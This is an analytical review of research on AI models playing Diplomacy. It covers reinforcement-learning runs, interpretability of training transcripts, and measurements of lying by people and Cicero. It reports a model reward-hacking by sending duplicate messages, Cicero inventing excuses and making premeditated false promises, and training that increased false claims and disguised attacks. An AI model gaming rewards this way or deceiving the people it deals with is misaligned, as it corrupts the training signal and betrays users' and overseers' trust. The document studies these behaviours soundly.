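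The results also varied widely by power. The model won every game as Russia but only 40% as France. If the powers were evenly spread, each had about 14 games, which gives the French figure a standard error of around 13 points. A gap of 60 points is still unlikely to be due to chance. France also doesn't seem to be a much weaker power, since it won 6.1% of the human games that Paquette and colleagues collected, and Russia won 6.6%. The model may have learned to play some parts of the map much better than others, or DumbBot may defend especially badly against Russia. Either way, the mix of powers affects the overall result. Replacing five French games with five Russian ones would add about three wins, more than a third of the reported improvement.

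The training was also unstable, and the reward collapsed after about 30 steps, each a round of playing games and adjusting the weights. In DipNet's self-play, Paquette and colleagues made about 20,000 updates, though to a far smaller network. In a league, the reward can fall because the opponents have improved, but a collapse more likely means that something has gone wrong with the model.

Li, Cao and colleagues observe that models trained on tasks with many turns often get worse as the number of turns grows. They attribute this to poor credit assignment and to drift. Short attempts finish first and are used to update the model while long ones are still running, so by the time the long ones are used for training, the model no longer plays as it did when they began. Clipping doesn't prevent this, because it limits the change in each token's probability separately. If every token in a stretch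 of 100 becomes 2% more probable, each is well within a limit of 20%, but the whole stretch becomes 7.2 times as probable. We can't tell from the reward alone whether this happened to Qwen.

All this comes from one engineer's project, with one model and a small test, and nobody appears to have repeated it. It is good evidence on practical matters, such as how many illegal orders a general model writes and how much a restriction helps, because those effects are large and easy to count. The evidence that reinforcement learning made the model a better player is weak, and we can't tell from this project how well a model would play after a longer and more stable run.

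DipNet won 74.8% of 950 games in which it played one power and DumbBot played the other six. Qwen's 80% is about 5 points higher, but the difference is only 1.2 times its standard error, and by the same standard Qwen was already level with DipNet before the training. The comparison also depends on the definition of a win. Paquette and colleagues counted only outright wins in the 74.8%, and listed separately another 9.2% of games in which DipNet finished with the most centres. If Qwen's 80% includes games that it was only leading when they stopped, it should be compared with 84.0%, which puts DipNet ahead.

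DumbBot is also too weak to separate good players from mediocre ones. Against six DipNets, it won none of its 950 games and lost every centre in 95% of them. In games with mixed players, Paquette and colleagues' skill ratings even put it slightly below a program that chooses legal orders at random, though the gap is smaller than the ratings' uncertainty. Experts could soon beat DipNet easily. In Gray and colleagues' tests, the top two finishers from the 2017 world championship averaged 39.1% over 35 games against six copies of DipNet, but 22.5% against six copies of the team's improved imitation policy. So even if Qwen clearly beat DipNet's record against DumbBot, its strength would remain uncertain. A few hundred games against six DipNets, the test used for DipLLM, would measure it much better.

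## What happened when a language model was trained by reinforcement learning in the full game?

Cicero's reinforcement learning used only games without messages. In December 2025, the company Good Start Labs trained a general language model by reinforcement learning in full-press games, where it wrote messages as well as orders. The company describes the run in *Diplomacy RL*, which accompanies the publicly downloadable trained weights. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues analyse transcripts of the games. Two of the six authors work for Good Start Labs.

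The model was Qwen3-235B, which has about 17 times as many weights as the Qwen model that Glickenhaus trained. It always played France. Six copies of Grok-4-fast, a general model from xAI, played the other powers, and their weights stayed fixed. The run used LoRA and GRPO and started from the general Qwen model, without first training it to imitate recorded games.

Qwen played 128 games for each update, in eight groups of 16. The games in each group started the same way and used the same random seed for the opponents. The run made 25 updates in 95 hours. Yan and colleagues put the total cost of training at about $30,000 and describe two runs of this size, one of which failed. If that figure covers both runs, each game cost about $4.70.

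### How the model saw and played the game

A language model needs software, usually called a harness, to turn the board into text and its answers into orders. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness that lets any general model play full-press Diplomacy without further training. For each unit, it lists the neighbouring provinces, the nearest enemy units and the nearest supply centres, with the path to each. The model also gets the recent orders and their results, its private diary and its latest ratings of the other powers, from enemy to ally. The players exchange messages before each round of moves, and the prompt then lists every legal order. If a model's answer is unusable, the harness prompts it again, and makes the unit hold if there is still no usable order.

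General models still make many mistakes under these conditions. Duffy and colleagues had each model play France in 20 games against copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion weights, and the game engine rejected 6–14% of the tested models' orders. Larger models tended to score higher. Prompt wording also had a large effect. Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games as France with the basic prompt and 9 of 10 with one that strongly encouraged attacking.

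For the training run, Good Start Labs had Qwen act through 12 tools. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that the program carries out, for example to list a unit's legal orders, send a message, submit orders, write in the diary, look up a rule or end the phase. Qwen had up to 40 turns per phase, and on each turn it wrote text and could make one or more calls.

Each game stopped after ten phases, where a phase is one round of moves, retreats or builds. Ten phases reach about the spring of 1904, which is too early for anyone to win and about four years before Cicero's league games ended. The model could therefore learn to open a game and make its first alliances, but it had no experience of the later stages, when a player has to stop a leader or decide whether to betray an old ally.

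### What the reward paid for

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), which applies GRPO to two-party bargaining, lists three difficulties that negotiation adds to this kind of training: the text keeps growing, the opponent may change, and the reward has to balance well-formed tool calls against good outcomes. Good Start Labs dealt with the first two by capping each game at 32,000 tokens and freezing the opponents, but the reward was harder to get right.

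| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gaining or losing a supply centre | +1.0 or −1.0 |
| Each centre above three, in every phase | +0.2 |
| Each message in a movement phase | +0.02 |
| Each message in a retreat or build phase | −0.05 |
| Each malformed tool call | −0.1 |
| Exceeding the length limit for the game | −0.5 |

If France took a centre in the fall of 1901 and kept it, it would receive a reward of 1.0 at once and 0.2 in each of nine phases, or 2.8 in all. France would have to send 140 messages to earn as much, so Yan and colleagues reasonably describe the reward for messages as small. They presumably added it to keep the model from skipping negotiation altogether.

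But capturing a centre takes skill and some luck, while sending a message always earns a reward. A player that sent one message on each of the 40 turns in a movement phase would earn a reward of 0.8, whatever the messages contained. If two games in a group ended with the same centres, the one with more messages would get the higher advantage.

### How much of the rise was better play?

From the first batch of games to the last, the mean reward rose from 2.20 to 7.01, while the average number of centres rose only from 3.93 to 4.87. Good Start Labs does not break down the reward, but the published figures allow a rough estimate of its parts.

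The table covers the five updates for which the company's description gives figures, and its last two columns are estimates. They assume that the centre figures are counts at the end of the game, that every game ran for ten phases without a retreat phase, and that France made its gains evenly in the falls of 1901, 1902 and 1903. France would then receive the 0.2 bonus for a centre in nine, six or three phases, depending on when it took the centre. Adding the initial 1.0 gives an average of 2.2 points per centre gained. "Everything else" means the payments for messages minus all the penalties.

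| Update | Mean reward | Centres | Turns per game | From centres | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 3.93 | 117 | 2.05 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 4.39 | 4.29 | 140 | 2.84 | 1.55 |
| 12 | 6.00 | 4.68 | 170 | 3.70 | 2.30 |
| 18 | 6.42 | 4.81 | 181 | 3.98 | 2.44 |
| 24 | 7.01 | 4.87 | 221 | 4.11 | 2.90 |

On these assumptions, centres account for 2.1 points of the 4.8-point rise in reward, or about 43%. If France had made all its gains in 1901, the earliest possible date, centres would account for 55%.

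Messages may have added about as many points as centres did. The average game grew by 104 turns, which would add 2.1 points if each additional turn contained one rewarded message. By the last update, "everything else" was worth 2.9 points, equal to the reward for 145 messages, or about 21 in each of seven movement phases. If the model was still incurring penalties, the number of rewarded messages would have to be higher.

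The figures between the first and last updates partly support this. After update 6, "everything else" grew by 1.35 points while the games grew by 81 turns, which would be worth 1.62 points at one message per turn. Before update 6, "everything else" grew by 1.40 points with only 23 more turns, so most of the early improvement probably came from something other than the extra turns. The model may have made fewer malformed calls, or its games may have got further before they hit the length limit.

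Between updates 18 and 24, the reward rose by 0.59 and the games became 40 turns longer, but France gained only 0.06 more centres, worth at most 0.17 points. Anyone watching only the reward would have thought the model was still getting much better at Diplomacy.

The largest uncertainty is what the company means by "centers". If the figure in the table is an average over all ten phases rather than the final count, France would have finished with more centres than that, and centres could explain around 70% of the rise. Games that ended early would also change the estimate.

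The rise in centres is probably real, because with 128 games per update, chance alone would rarely move the average by almost a whole centre. But the final level is modest. One seventh of the 34 centres is 4.86, so the trained France ended up with almost exactly an even share of the map, assuming that nearly every centre had an owner by then. It had also trained against the same six opponents it faced in these games, so it may have learned their particular weaknesses.

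The company had planned 240 updates and stopped after 25. Glickenhaus's reward collapsed after about 30 steps, so this run was too short to show whether a larger model with fixed opponents avoids that problem. At the same price per update, all 240 would have cost between $140,000 and $290,000, depending on whether the $30,000 covered both runs or only one.

### Looking for learned behaviour in the transcripts

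Thousands of games are too many for anyone to read, so Yan and colleagues searched them with a sparse autoencoder. When a language model reads a text, it represents each token by a list of thousands of numbers, its activations. A single number usually plays a part in many unrelated ideas, which makes the list hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the list, $\mathbf{x}$, into a much longer one, $\mathbf{z}$, and then tries to rebuild the original from it. Training minimises

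$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_j |z_j|$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the rebuilt list. The first term measures the error in rebuilding, and the second pushes the entries of $\mathbf{z}$ towards zero. Since only a few entries can be active for any token, each tends to stand for something specific, such as royal titles. Researchers call these entries features.

The autoencoder was built for a different model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, and had about 262,000 features. Yan and colleagues ran the transcripts of Qwen's games through Gemma, so the features describe what Qwen wrote, not how Qwen produced it. They calculated how strongly each feature's activity in Qwen's own text correlated with the stage of training across 900 games from the successful run. A language model then wrote an explanation of each promising feature and grouped similar ones into broader hypotheses,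 such as "the model increasingly issues ultimatums". As an alternative, the team had language models summarise the games and suggest hypotheses from the summaries.

To test a hypothesis, the team showed three language models two short excerpts, one from the first five updates and one from the last five, and asked which came later. A hypothesis passed if reading it made the models significantly more accurate. Of the 29 grouped hypotheses, 26 passed, compared with 9 of 20 single features and 3 of 14 hypotheses from the summaries. The team chose one excerpt in each pair because it showed the behaviour described in the hypothesis. The test therefore shows that the behaviour, when it occurs, helps identify the stage of training, but not that it occurs often.

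The hypotheses were less useful to people. In a second test with 32 volunteers, seven of the 12 hypotheses from the autoencoder improved accuracy and five reduced it. Without a hypothesis, the volunteers were right about 48% of the time, no better than guessing. They were right every time when told that the model increasingly divided the map into "my territory" and "your domain". When they were told to expect more foreign languages, their accuracy fell to 20%, partly because several pairs contained none. Each hypothesis was tested on only five pairs of excerpts, so these percentages are rough.

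Expert opinion was not a good guide to which hypotheses would help either. Three developers of the training environment had rated the hypotheses from summaries as the most helpful, but of the six that the volunteers tried, only the hypothesis that France increasingly targeted Germany improved their accuracy.

### Emperors and duplicate messages

In one of the clearest changes, the model increasingly wrote like an emperor. It adopted royal titles, referred to Napoleon and made grand statements about its dominion. Four related features grew during training, two of them sharply at update 13, and keyword counts showed the same trend. When they knew about this habit, the language-model judges were 47 percentage points more accurate at telling late games from early ones, and people were 35 points more accurate.

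The reward included nothing about emperors. The imperial style might have had a favourable effect on Grok, but it might also have spread by accident. If a few games with imperial messages happened to go well, GRPO would make the style more common even if it hadn't helped. The company also used no penalty for departing from the original model, and such a penalty would have discouraged this drift. The hypotheses about behaviours that became more common also include foreign languages and garbled text, and it's hard to see how garbled text would help France.

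More predictably, the reward for messages led Qwen to send the same message several times in a movement phase, earning 0.02 each time. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. A simple rule against verbatim repetition, like the one in Cicero's filters, could have withheld the reward for duplicates.

While looking into this, Yan and colleagues noticed that the model also wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. The two behaviors increased together, and simple text searches confirmed both. The team concludes that reward hacking can spread to similar actions that bring no reward. This is plausible because sending a message and writing a diary entry are both tool calls that contain free text, so a small change to the weights that makes the model repeat one may easily make it repeat the other.

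The evidence is a correlation in one training run, so other explanations remain possible. The diary might have grown repetitive because the games became longer, or because duplicate entries were common in games that earned a high reward for other reasons. The team could have tested its explanation by training again without the reward for messages and checking whether duplicate diary entries still appeared. They did not, which is understandable because a single run cost $15,000 or more.

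Repetition would probably do more harm in games with people. A human who received the same proposal five times might suspect that the sender was a program, or stop reading. Grok's weights never changed, so it could not learn over the 3,184 games to ignore a player that repeated itself.

### The run that failed

The company's other run used the same kind of game but stopped improving. The two runs earned similar rewards at first and separated only at update 9. To look for an earlier sign of trouble, Yan and colleagues trained a simple classifier at each update to tell which run a game came from, using 20 features from the autoencoder. They measured how often it could correctly tell which was which when given one random game from each run, where guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored 80% at update 6 and close to 100% after update 9.

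Most of the difference came from one feature, which was active when the model correctly used the tool that ends a phase. In the successful run, the model began using this tool much more from update 6, while in the failed run it never learned to.

If a model doesn't end a phase, it can spend all 40 turns on it. Ten phases of 40 turns would leave only 80 tokens per turn within the length limit, including the program's replies. Such a model would often reach the limit before the tenth phase. It would then receive the 0.5 penalty and lose the chance to collect centres in the remaining phases. Learning to finish phases may explain part of the successful run's early rise in reward.

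The three updates of warning would have been valuable, since each update took almost four hours. But a classifier can tell two runs apart without having found a sign of failure, because any two runs may develop different habits, including harmless ones. With only one failed run, there is no way to check whether the same signal would predict the next failure. A simple count of how often the model ended a phase would have given the same warning, although the autoencoder can identify what to count before anyone has thought of it.

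### Teaching the same habits with a prompt

If the behaviours that increased during training help France to win, an untrained model might improve by copying them. Yan and colleagues tested this with a version of Qwen3 that had not been trained on Diplomacy. France played one set of games with the standard prompt and another with a prompt that also described ten behaviours, each with three examples of the model's writing from the training games. The behaviours included building coalitions against a common enemy, offering explicit exchanges, issuing ultimatums, claiming spheres of influence and focusing on Germany.

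The average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, an increase of 14.2% according to the paper. The standard deviations were 2.24 and 8.06. Yan and colleagues report ten games in each set and a $t$ statistic of 2.91, with a $p$-value of 0.006. The $t$ statistic divides the difference between the averages by its standard error, and for two sets of $n$ games each it is

$$t = \frac{43.65 - 38.20}{\sqrt{(8.06^2 + 2.24^2)/n}}$$

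With $n = 10$, this gives 2.06, and the $p$-value is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The reported 2.91 requires $n = 20$. Either the team played 20 games in each set and described them wrongly, or it entered the wrong number in the calculation, in which case the result is only suggestive.

The percentage also depends on how the score works. The harness's score adds up the years a player survives, the centres it holds at the end and, for an outright winner, the years left before the cutoff. If the test used this score with the harness's usual cutoff of 1925, a player would get about 25 points just for surviving. An average of 38.2 would then mean roughly 13 centres, and 5.45 more points would be a large improvement. The much wider spread with the longer prompt could come from a few early wins.

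Even if the improvement is real, the ten behaviours may not have caused it. The added prompt was full of confident, aggressive examples, and Duffy and colleagues had already found that a prompt urging attack could triple a small model's wins. A fairer comparison would have given the other France an equally long and aggressive prompt without the learned behaviours. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the behaviours only in combination. At least two of them, the focus on Germany and a preference for risky openings, match hypotheses from the language-model summaries rather than the autoencoder's list.

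The test also leaves out the trained model, so it shows at most that an untrained model can benefit from advice taken from the training games. If adding a page of advice to the prompt gives much of the benefit of training, it would do so with far less compute, but nobody has compared the two.

### Does the training help with other tasks?

Alex Duffy, the company's chief executive and first author of the harness paper, makes a broader claim in *We Trained an AI on a Board Game* (2026). He reports that Qwen3-235B, after training on thousands of rounds of Diplomacy, improved by over 10% on other games, including the card game Hanabi and the word game Wordle. He says it also did better on Tau2, which tests how well AI agents handle customer support conversations, and on AssetOpsBench, IBM's test of industrial tasks such as equipment monitoring, but he gives no figures for these two.

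Duffy's explanation is that Diplomacy trains a model to keep track of a changing situation and communicate strategically, which customer support also requires. That could be right, but a simpler possibility is that a model does better on tests for agents because it has practised using tools. The training penalised malformed tool calls and rewarded a model for getting through long tasks with many steps. If tool practice explains the improvement, a simpler game or an office task might work just as well. A comparison with a model trained for equally long on something else would help to separate the two explanations, but the article doesn't report one, or say how many benchmarks the company tried.

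The company has a commercial interest in the result. Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* (2025) describes the company's business as producing reinforcement learning data from games for the leading AI labs. Every, which published both articles, is also a shareholder. The claim that games improve a model's other abilities may still be true, but it is the company's main sales argument, and so far it rests on one article that doesn't describe the tests in detail.

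Duffy also writes that Arcee, an American AI lab, is using the company's Diplomacy environment to train its Trinity models, including one with 400 billion weights. This is the only sign so far of another full-press training run. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a short stage of reinforcement learning but does not mention a Diplomacy environment in it, and its benchmarks are general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Any Diplomacy training may have come after the preview model in that report. Arcee has not shown how well a Trinity model plays Diplomacy.

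### The missing tests

Every published score of the trained model comes from its own training games. Good Start Labs acknowledges that the run had no held-out evaluation, meaning games set aside to measure progress under conditions the model did not train on. The most useful evaluation would put the trained and untrained versions of Qwen in the same seat against opponents other than Grok-4-fast, with no reward for messages, and let the games run beyond 1904. The trained weights and the harness are public, and a 20-game test of one model cost Duffy and colleagues between $15 and $250, which is very little compared with the cost of the training.

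Such a test should also include the other six powers. France starts in a corner of the map, near unowned centres in Spain and Portugal, and a model that has only played France may have learned little about defending Austria, which has rivals on every side. Glickenhaus's model was much stronger as Russia than as France.

Nobody has reported a game between the trained model and either a person or Cicero, and its training results can't substitute for such games. Cicero's 25.8% is a sum-of-squares score from longer games with people, while Qwen's 4.87 is a count of centres after about three years against six copies of one program. Converting that count into a score like Cicero's would also require knowing how the other six powers divided the remaining 29 centres.

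## What counts as dishonesty in Diplomacy, and how honest are people and Cicero?

Diplomacy players can mislead each other without lying, and they can break their word without planning to. Suppose England has fleets in London and the North Sea, and France asks it to stay out of the English Channel this turn. In each version below, an English fleet enters the Channel anyway.

| Case | What England writes | What England plans at that moment |
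|---|---|---|
| Lie | "Yes, I'll stay out." | To enter the Channel |
| Sincere promise, later broken | "Yes, I'll stay out." | To stay out, until Germany warns that France is going in |
| Misleading truth | "My fleet in London isn't moving." | To enter with the fleet in the North Sea |
| Silence | Nothing | To enter the Channel |
| Feint | Nothing, but last turn its fleet supported a French army | To enter once France is off guard |

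England's words and orders are the same in the lie and the sincere promise, and only its intention differs. If England promises to stay out while planning to attack, then decides the attack is too risky, its orders will match its words even though it lied. Other lies, such as a made-up story that Germany is plotting against France, aren't about the sender's orders.

Feints are possible even in no-press games. In *AI Finds A Way*, the expert player Markus Zijlstra recalls a no-press game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus entered one of his home centres, but then repeatedly supported his units for no tactical purpose. He took this as an offer to cooperate and left himself a little open, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. Diplodocus may not have planned this from the start. Supporting Austria may have looked best on one turn and attacking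 it on the next.

Some definitions of deception don't depend on intentions. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Park and colleagues chose this definition because it's hard to say whether an AI system has beliefs. The definition covers feints and can cover misleading truths, so a program that never lies in the strict sense may still count as deceptive.

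### Four ways to measure honesty

The most direct method is to ask the players. For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov and colleagues had players mark during 12 games whether each message they sent was a lie and whether they believed each message they received. Of these measures, only the sender's label records intention, but it depends on the sender's honesty towards the researchers and on what the sender considers a lie. The receiver's label measures suspicion, which can be wrong.

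Researchers can also compare messages with the orders that follow. Wongkamjan and colleagues did this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, their study of Cicero, by training a parser to turn English sentences into a structured form that shows which orders the sender has committed to. The program records a broken commitment when the sender's final orders don't include one of these. This method doesn't distinguish a lie from a change of mind, and it misses false offers of alliance because they name no order. The parser also makes mistakes. When Italy promised to retreat to Budapest if it lost Serbia, the parser recorded a promise to move to Serbia.

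For a program, researchers may be able to compare each message with the program's plan at the time. This is fairly simple for Cicero, which has a set of intended orders behind every message. A general language model has no separate planner, so researchers have to use its private diary or written reasoning. If a model privately writes that it will promise France peace and then attack, that is strong evidence of a lie. The lack of such a note is much weaker evidence of honesty because, as Park and colleagues point out, the reasons a model gives are often not the real reasons for its output.

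A language model can also judge whether a message is deceptive. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on this task, giving it the position, the message and a forecast of the sender's orders. In a sample of 1,000 messages with 80 lies, it flagged 45.5% of the messages as deceptive. Only 9.5% of those were lies, barely more than the 8% expected from random flagging. The model tended to treat any difference between the message and the forecast as deception. A stronger model might do much better, but researchers would still need to test it on labelled messages before relying on its estimates of how often players lie.

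The same team did better by checking whether offers were too good to be true. Suppose Germany proposes a joint plan to France. Write $u_F$ and $u_G$ for the future rewards that Cicero's value network estimates for France and Germany, given what France does and then what Germany does. The team calculated three numbers:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{bait} &= u_F(\text{accept}, \text{keep}) - u_F(\text{decline}, \text{keep}) \\
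\text{switch} &= u_F(\text{accept}, \text{keep}) - u_F(\text{accept}, \text{betray}) \\
\text{edge} &= u_G(\text{accept}, \text{betray}) - u_G(\text{decline}, \text{betray})
\end{aligned}
$$

For example, if France can expect 20% by accepting an honest offer, 16% by declining it and 9% by accepting a false one, the bait is 4 points and the switch is 11. If Germany would earn 22% by betraying France when France accepts and 17% when France declines, the edge is 5 points. A classifier that used these numbers along with the wording of the message flagged 20 messages in the same sample, 19 of them lies. It missed the other 61 lies, mostly because they contained no specific orders to evaluate.

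### How often do people lie, and who notices?

In the games from *It Takes Two to Lie*, senders marked 842 of 17,289 messages as lies, or 4.9%. Wongkamjan and colleagues later sorted these lies by type and found that 286 involved deceptive moves. Far fewer involved feigned loyalty, false excuses or withheld information, and more than half were labelled "other". So comparing messages with orders can probably detect only about a third of human lies.

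*More Victories, Less Cooperation* provides a second set of labels. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 full-press games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The human players knew some opponents were programs, but not which ones. They had ten minutes to negotiate each turn, and most games ended after 14 rounds of moves.

People marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, and 45 of their messages to one another. The paper gives these as 3.7% and 0.6%, but both are shares of all the messages people sent. As shares of the messages sent to each kind of recipient, the rates are 5.3% for Cicero and 2.0% for other people. People lied to Cicero more than twice as often, perhaps because they thought a program would not hold a grudge. The human rate of lying also varies between sets of games, since it was 2.0% here and 4.9% in the earlier games.

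Recipients rarely noticed lies. They suspected 162 of the 2,276 messages they received from other people, but only five of the 45 that senders had marked as lies. That is 11% of the lies, compared with 7% of the other messages. With only 45 lies, this difference could easily be chance.

Lies and broken promises were also mostly different messages. Experts checked 1,611 human messages from four of the games and judged 16 of them deceptive. The senders had marked only three of these as lies. In one game, Germany asked to keep Burgundy clear, and France agreed, marked its reply as true and then moved into Burgundy. France may have changed its mind or labelled the message wrongly. The senders also marked as lies 72 messages that the experts did not recognise as deceptive.

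### What Cicero's designers promised

Bakhtin and colleagues tried to keep Cicero honest about the current turn by tying its messages to a single set of planned orders. They also filtered part of its training data to remove the turns that looked most like lies. They found these turns by calculating how likely the next turn was to begin with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn".

In a small test, the filter caught only 65% of messages that contradicted Cicero's plan. The team described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners" but acknowledged that it occasionally contradicted its plans. In a Reddit Q&A, team members posting as MetaAI_Official wrote that Cicero might change its mind about its moves but "does not intentionally lie".

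Park and colleagues dispute this, citing transcripts of Cicero's games. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would help defend the North Sea, and afterwards told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because Cicero made the promise after agreeing to the attack. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to attack first.

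The North Sea case is strong evidence that Cicero could deceive in a way people would call lying. It's less clear that Cicero planned to deceive, because the transcripts include its messages but not the orders it intended. Its safeguards also covered only some of the promises it could make. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, the planner chose orders for the current turn only, and a model that imitated people filled in the later ones. A promise about next year was therefore based on a guess at what a human would say, not on a plan Cicero had made.

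The safeguards also did not check statements about anything other than orders. After a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The designers had blocked about 100 words and phrases to prevent such inventions, but this one got through.

Zijlstra, who worked on Cicero, says in *AI Finds A Way* that Cicero often stopped writing to a player when it was about to do something that player would dislike. He explains that the candidate messages were honest about the plan, so the filter for strategically harmful messages rejected them all. On the next turn, Cicero would often write something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time", which was false because it had received the message. Players often forgave it and kept cooperating. Zijlstra presumes that Cicero learned this excuse from its training data, where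 people often apologise this way after a silence.

His explanation of the silences doesn't quite match the published design, in which this filter discarded at most three of eight candidate messages. Other filters may have removed the rest. Either way, a rule against stating false plans didn't stop Cicero from hiding its real plans and then lying about why it had gone quiet. His account doesn't show how often this happened.

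### Cicero's record in 24 games

Wongkamjan and colleagues measured actual rates in the games they ran. People entered their planned orders before each negotiation, and the researchers counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient gave an order that the sender had suggested and that was not in the recipient's plan.

| Measure | People | Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to people that broke a commitment | 1.5% | 0.8% |
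| Messages to Cicero that broke a commitment | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Messages to people that the recipient suspected | 7.1% | 14.4% |
| Successful attempts to persuade people | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| Successful attempts to persuade Cicero | 8.6% | 7.0% |

Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often per message as people did, yet people suspected it twice as often. But the automatic count of broken commitments is rough. In a check of 4,792 messages, experts agreed with only 20 of the 39 cases it detected and found eight it had missed.

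Counting by message also makes a talkative player look more honest. Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat in each game, and people sent about 107. The program detected 1.3 broken commitments per seat for Cicero and 1.4 for people. But more messages also produce more false detections. If false detections are equally common per message for both, correcting for them and for missed cases gives about 0.7 for Cicero and 1.4 for people. So Cicero probably did keep its word better than people, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

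Cicero's low success at persuading people may have been due as much to players recognizing it as a program as to its arguments. By the end of a game, players were good at identifying the programs, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 1 means finding every program without a false accusation. Some may have ignored good suggestions because they came from a machine. Cicero may have been more persuasive in the original league, where nobody was told which player it was.

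Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. People finished with fewer centres on average than Cicero with every power, from 0.2 fewer as Italy to 6.9 fewer as Austria.

To find out how much talking contributed, the team also ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers but only three could send messages. Depending on the game, those three sent Cicero's normal messages, only messages about game actions, or random messages from old human games. The best of these options gained a power 0.2 centres more than random messages did (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres.

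This supports the team's conclusion that Cicero won mainly through strategy, but it doesn't show that messages are useless against people. Copies of Cicero predict one another's moves well without talking, and the table shows they are hard to persuade. With people, a silent player might find it much harder to make allies. The team planned to test a version of Cicero with restricted messages against people, but the paper doesn't include those games.

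### What a trained model should be compared with

For a general model trained on Diplomacy, the closest benchmarks are the rates of broken commitments to people, 1.5% for humans and 0.8% for Cicero. The same program would have to count the model's broken commitments, since another parser would make different mistakes. Telling two such rates apart reliably takes about 3,000 messages from each player, or roughly 15 games at Cicero's pace. Researchers should also report the number of broken commitments per game, because a model can lower its rate per message by repeating harmless messages without becoming more honest.

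The human lie rates, from 2.0% to 5.3%, are harder to use because they come from senders' own labels and Cicero has no equivalent figure. A language model's lie rate would have to come from its plans or written reasoning, so it would not measure quite the same thing.

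## Does training make a language model less honest in negotiation?

No published study has counted a language model's lies or broken promises in Diplomacy before and after training it on the game. The evidence is indirect and comes from hints in the transcripts of the full-press runs and from experiments in which researchers trained models to bargain, persuade an audience or play hidden-identity games. In most of these experiments, rewarding success made the models more misleading, though they did not always tell more outright lies.

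### Learning from search and from people

DipLLM never sends or reads messages, so its training provides no evidence about honesty. If someone added a second model to write messages, DipLLM would make the promised moves only when it rated them best, and it would break the other promises without intending to deceive.

Imitation should pull a model's rate of lying towards the rate in its examples. Diplomacy players marked between 2.0% and 5.3% of their messages as lies, so imitating them might make a model that lies less often than that less honest, and one that lies more often more honest. General models don't necessarily start out honest. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) tested untrained models in a game about a shared environment, where they could attack one another and declared each turn what they would do next. Their next action contradicted 44% of these declarations when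 the instructions did not permit lying, and 65% when they did. These rates aren't directly comparable with the human ones, because some contradictions may have been changes of plan rather than lies, and the human figures count all messages, not only declared plans.

Nobody appears to have measured how imitating Diplomacy players affects a model's honesty. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models on human messages and compared them with people on style, but not on truthfulness. Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did, but it also had a planner and filters, so its record doesn't isolate the effect of imitation.

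*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) provides indirect evidence from hidden-role games, in which a few players conceal which side they are on. He, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small general model, to imitate turns from games that stronger language models had won. After this imitation stage, the hidden players knowingly said something false in 13% of their speeches, down from 20%. Outright falsification also fell outside the games, from 62% to 47% of conversations on AI-LieDar, a test that gives an assistant a reason to hide bad news from a user. The training examples came from other models, so human examples might have a different effect.

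Selecting examples by their success, as Li and colleagues did, adds a risk. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested similar selection with two models of 8 billion weights each. The models wrote two versions of each sales pitch for a product, campaign statement for a candidate and social media post about a news story, and a simulated audience of 20 characters chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned each model on the more popular versions. A second training method also taught the models to predict the audience's comments. Another language model checked the resulting texts for false claims.

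| Model and type of false claim | Before training | Trained on popular versions | Also trained on comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misrepresented products | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Llama, misrepresented products | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, election disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Llama, election disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
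| Llama, social media disinformation | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Including two further measures, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, nine of ten rates rose under each form of training, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. But chance could easily produce some of the increases. The 57% relative rise in the first row is only about five more pitches, if the test used one pitch for each of its 1,024 products. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is too large to be chance, but Llama's rate fell.

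Success and dishonesty also didn't always go together. Qwen's sales pitches were hardly more popular after training. Unlike an audience that reads a single pitch and never finds out whether it was true, a Diplomacy player sees everyone's orders a few minutes after reading their promises.

### Signs of deception in the full-press runs

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* lists the hypotheses that Claude Opus 4.5 proposed after reading summaries of the training games. One was that France increasingly used its messages to hide attacks, often by suggesting peace or a demilitarised zone just before it attacked.

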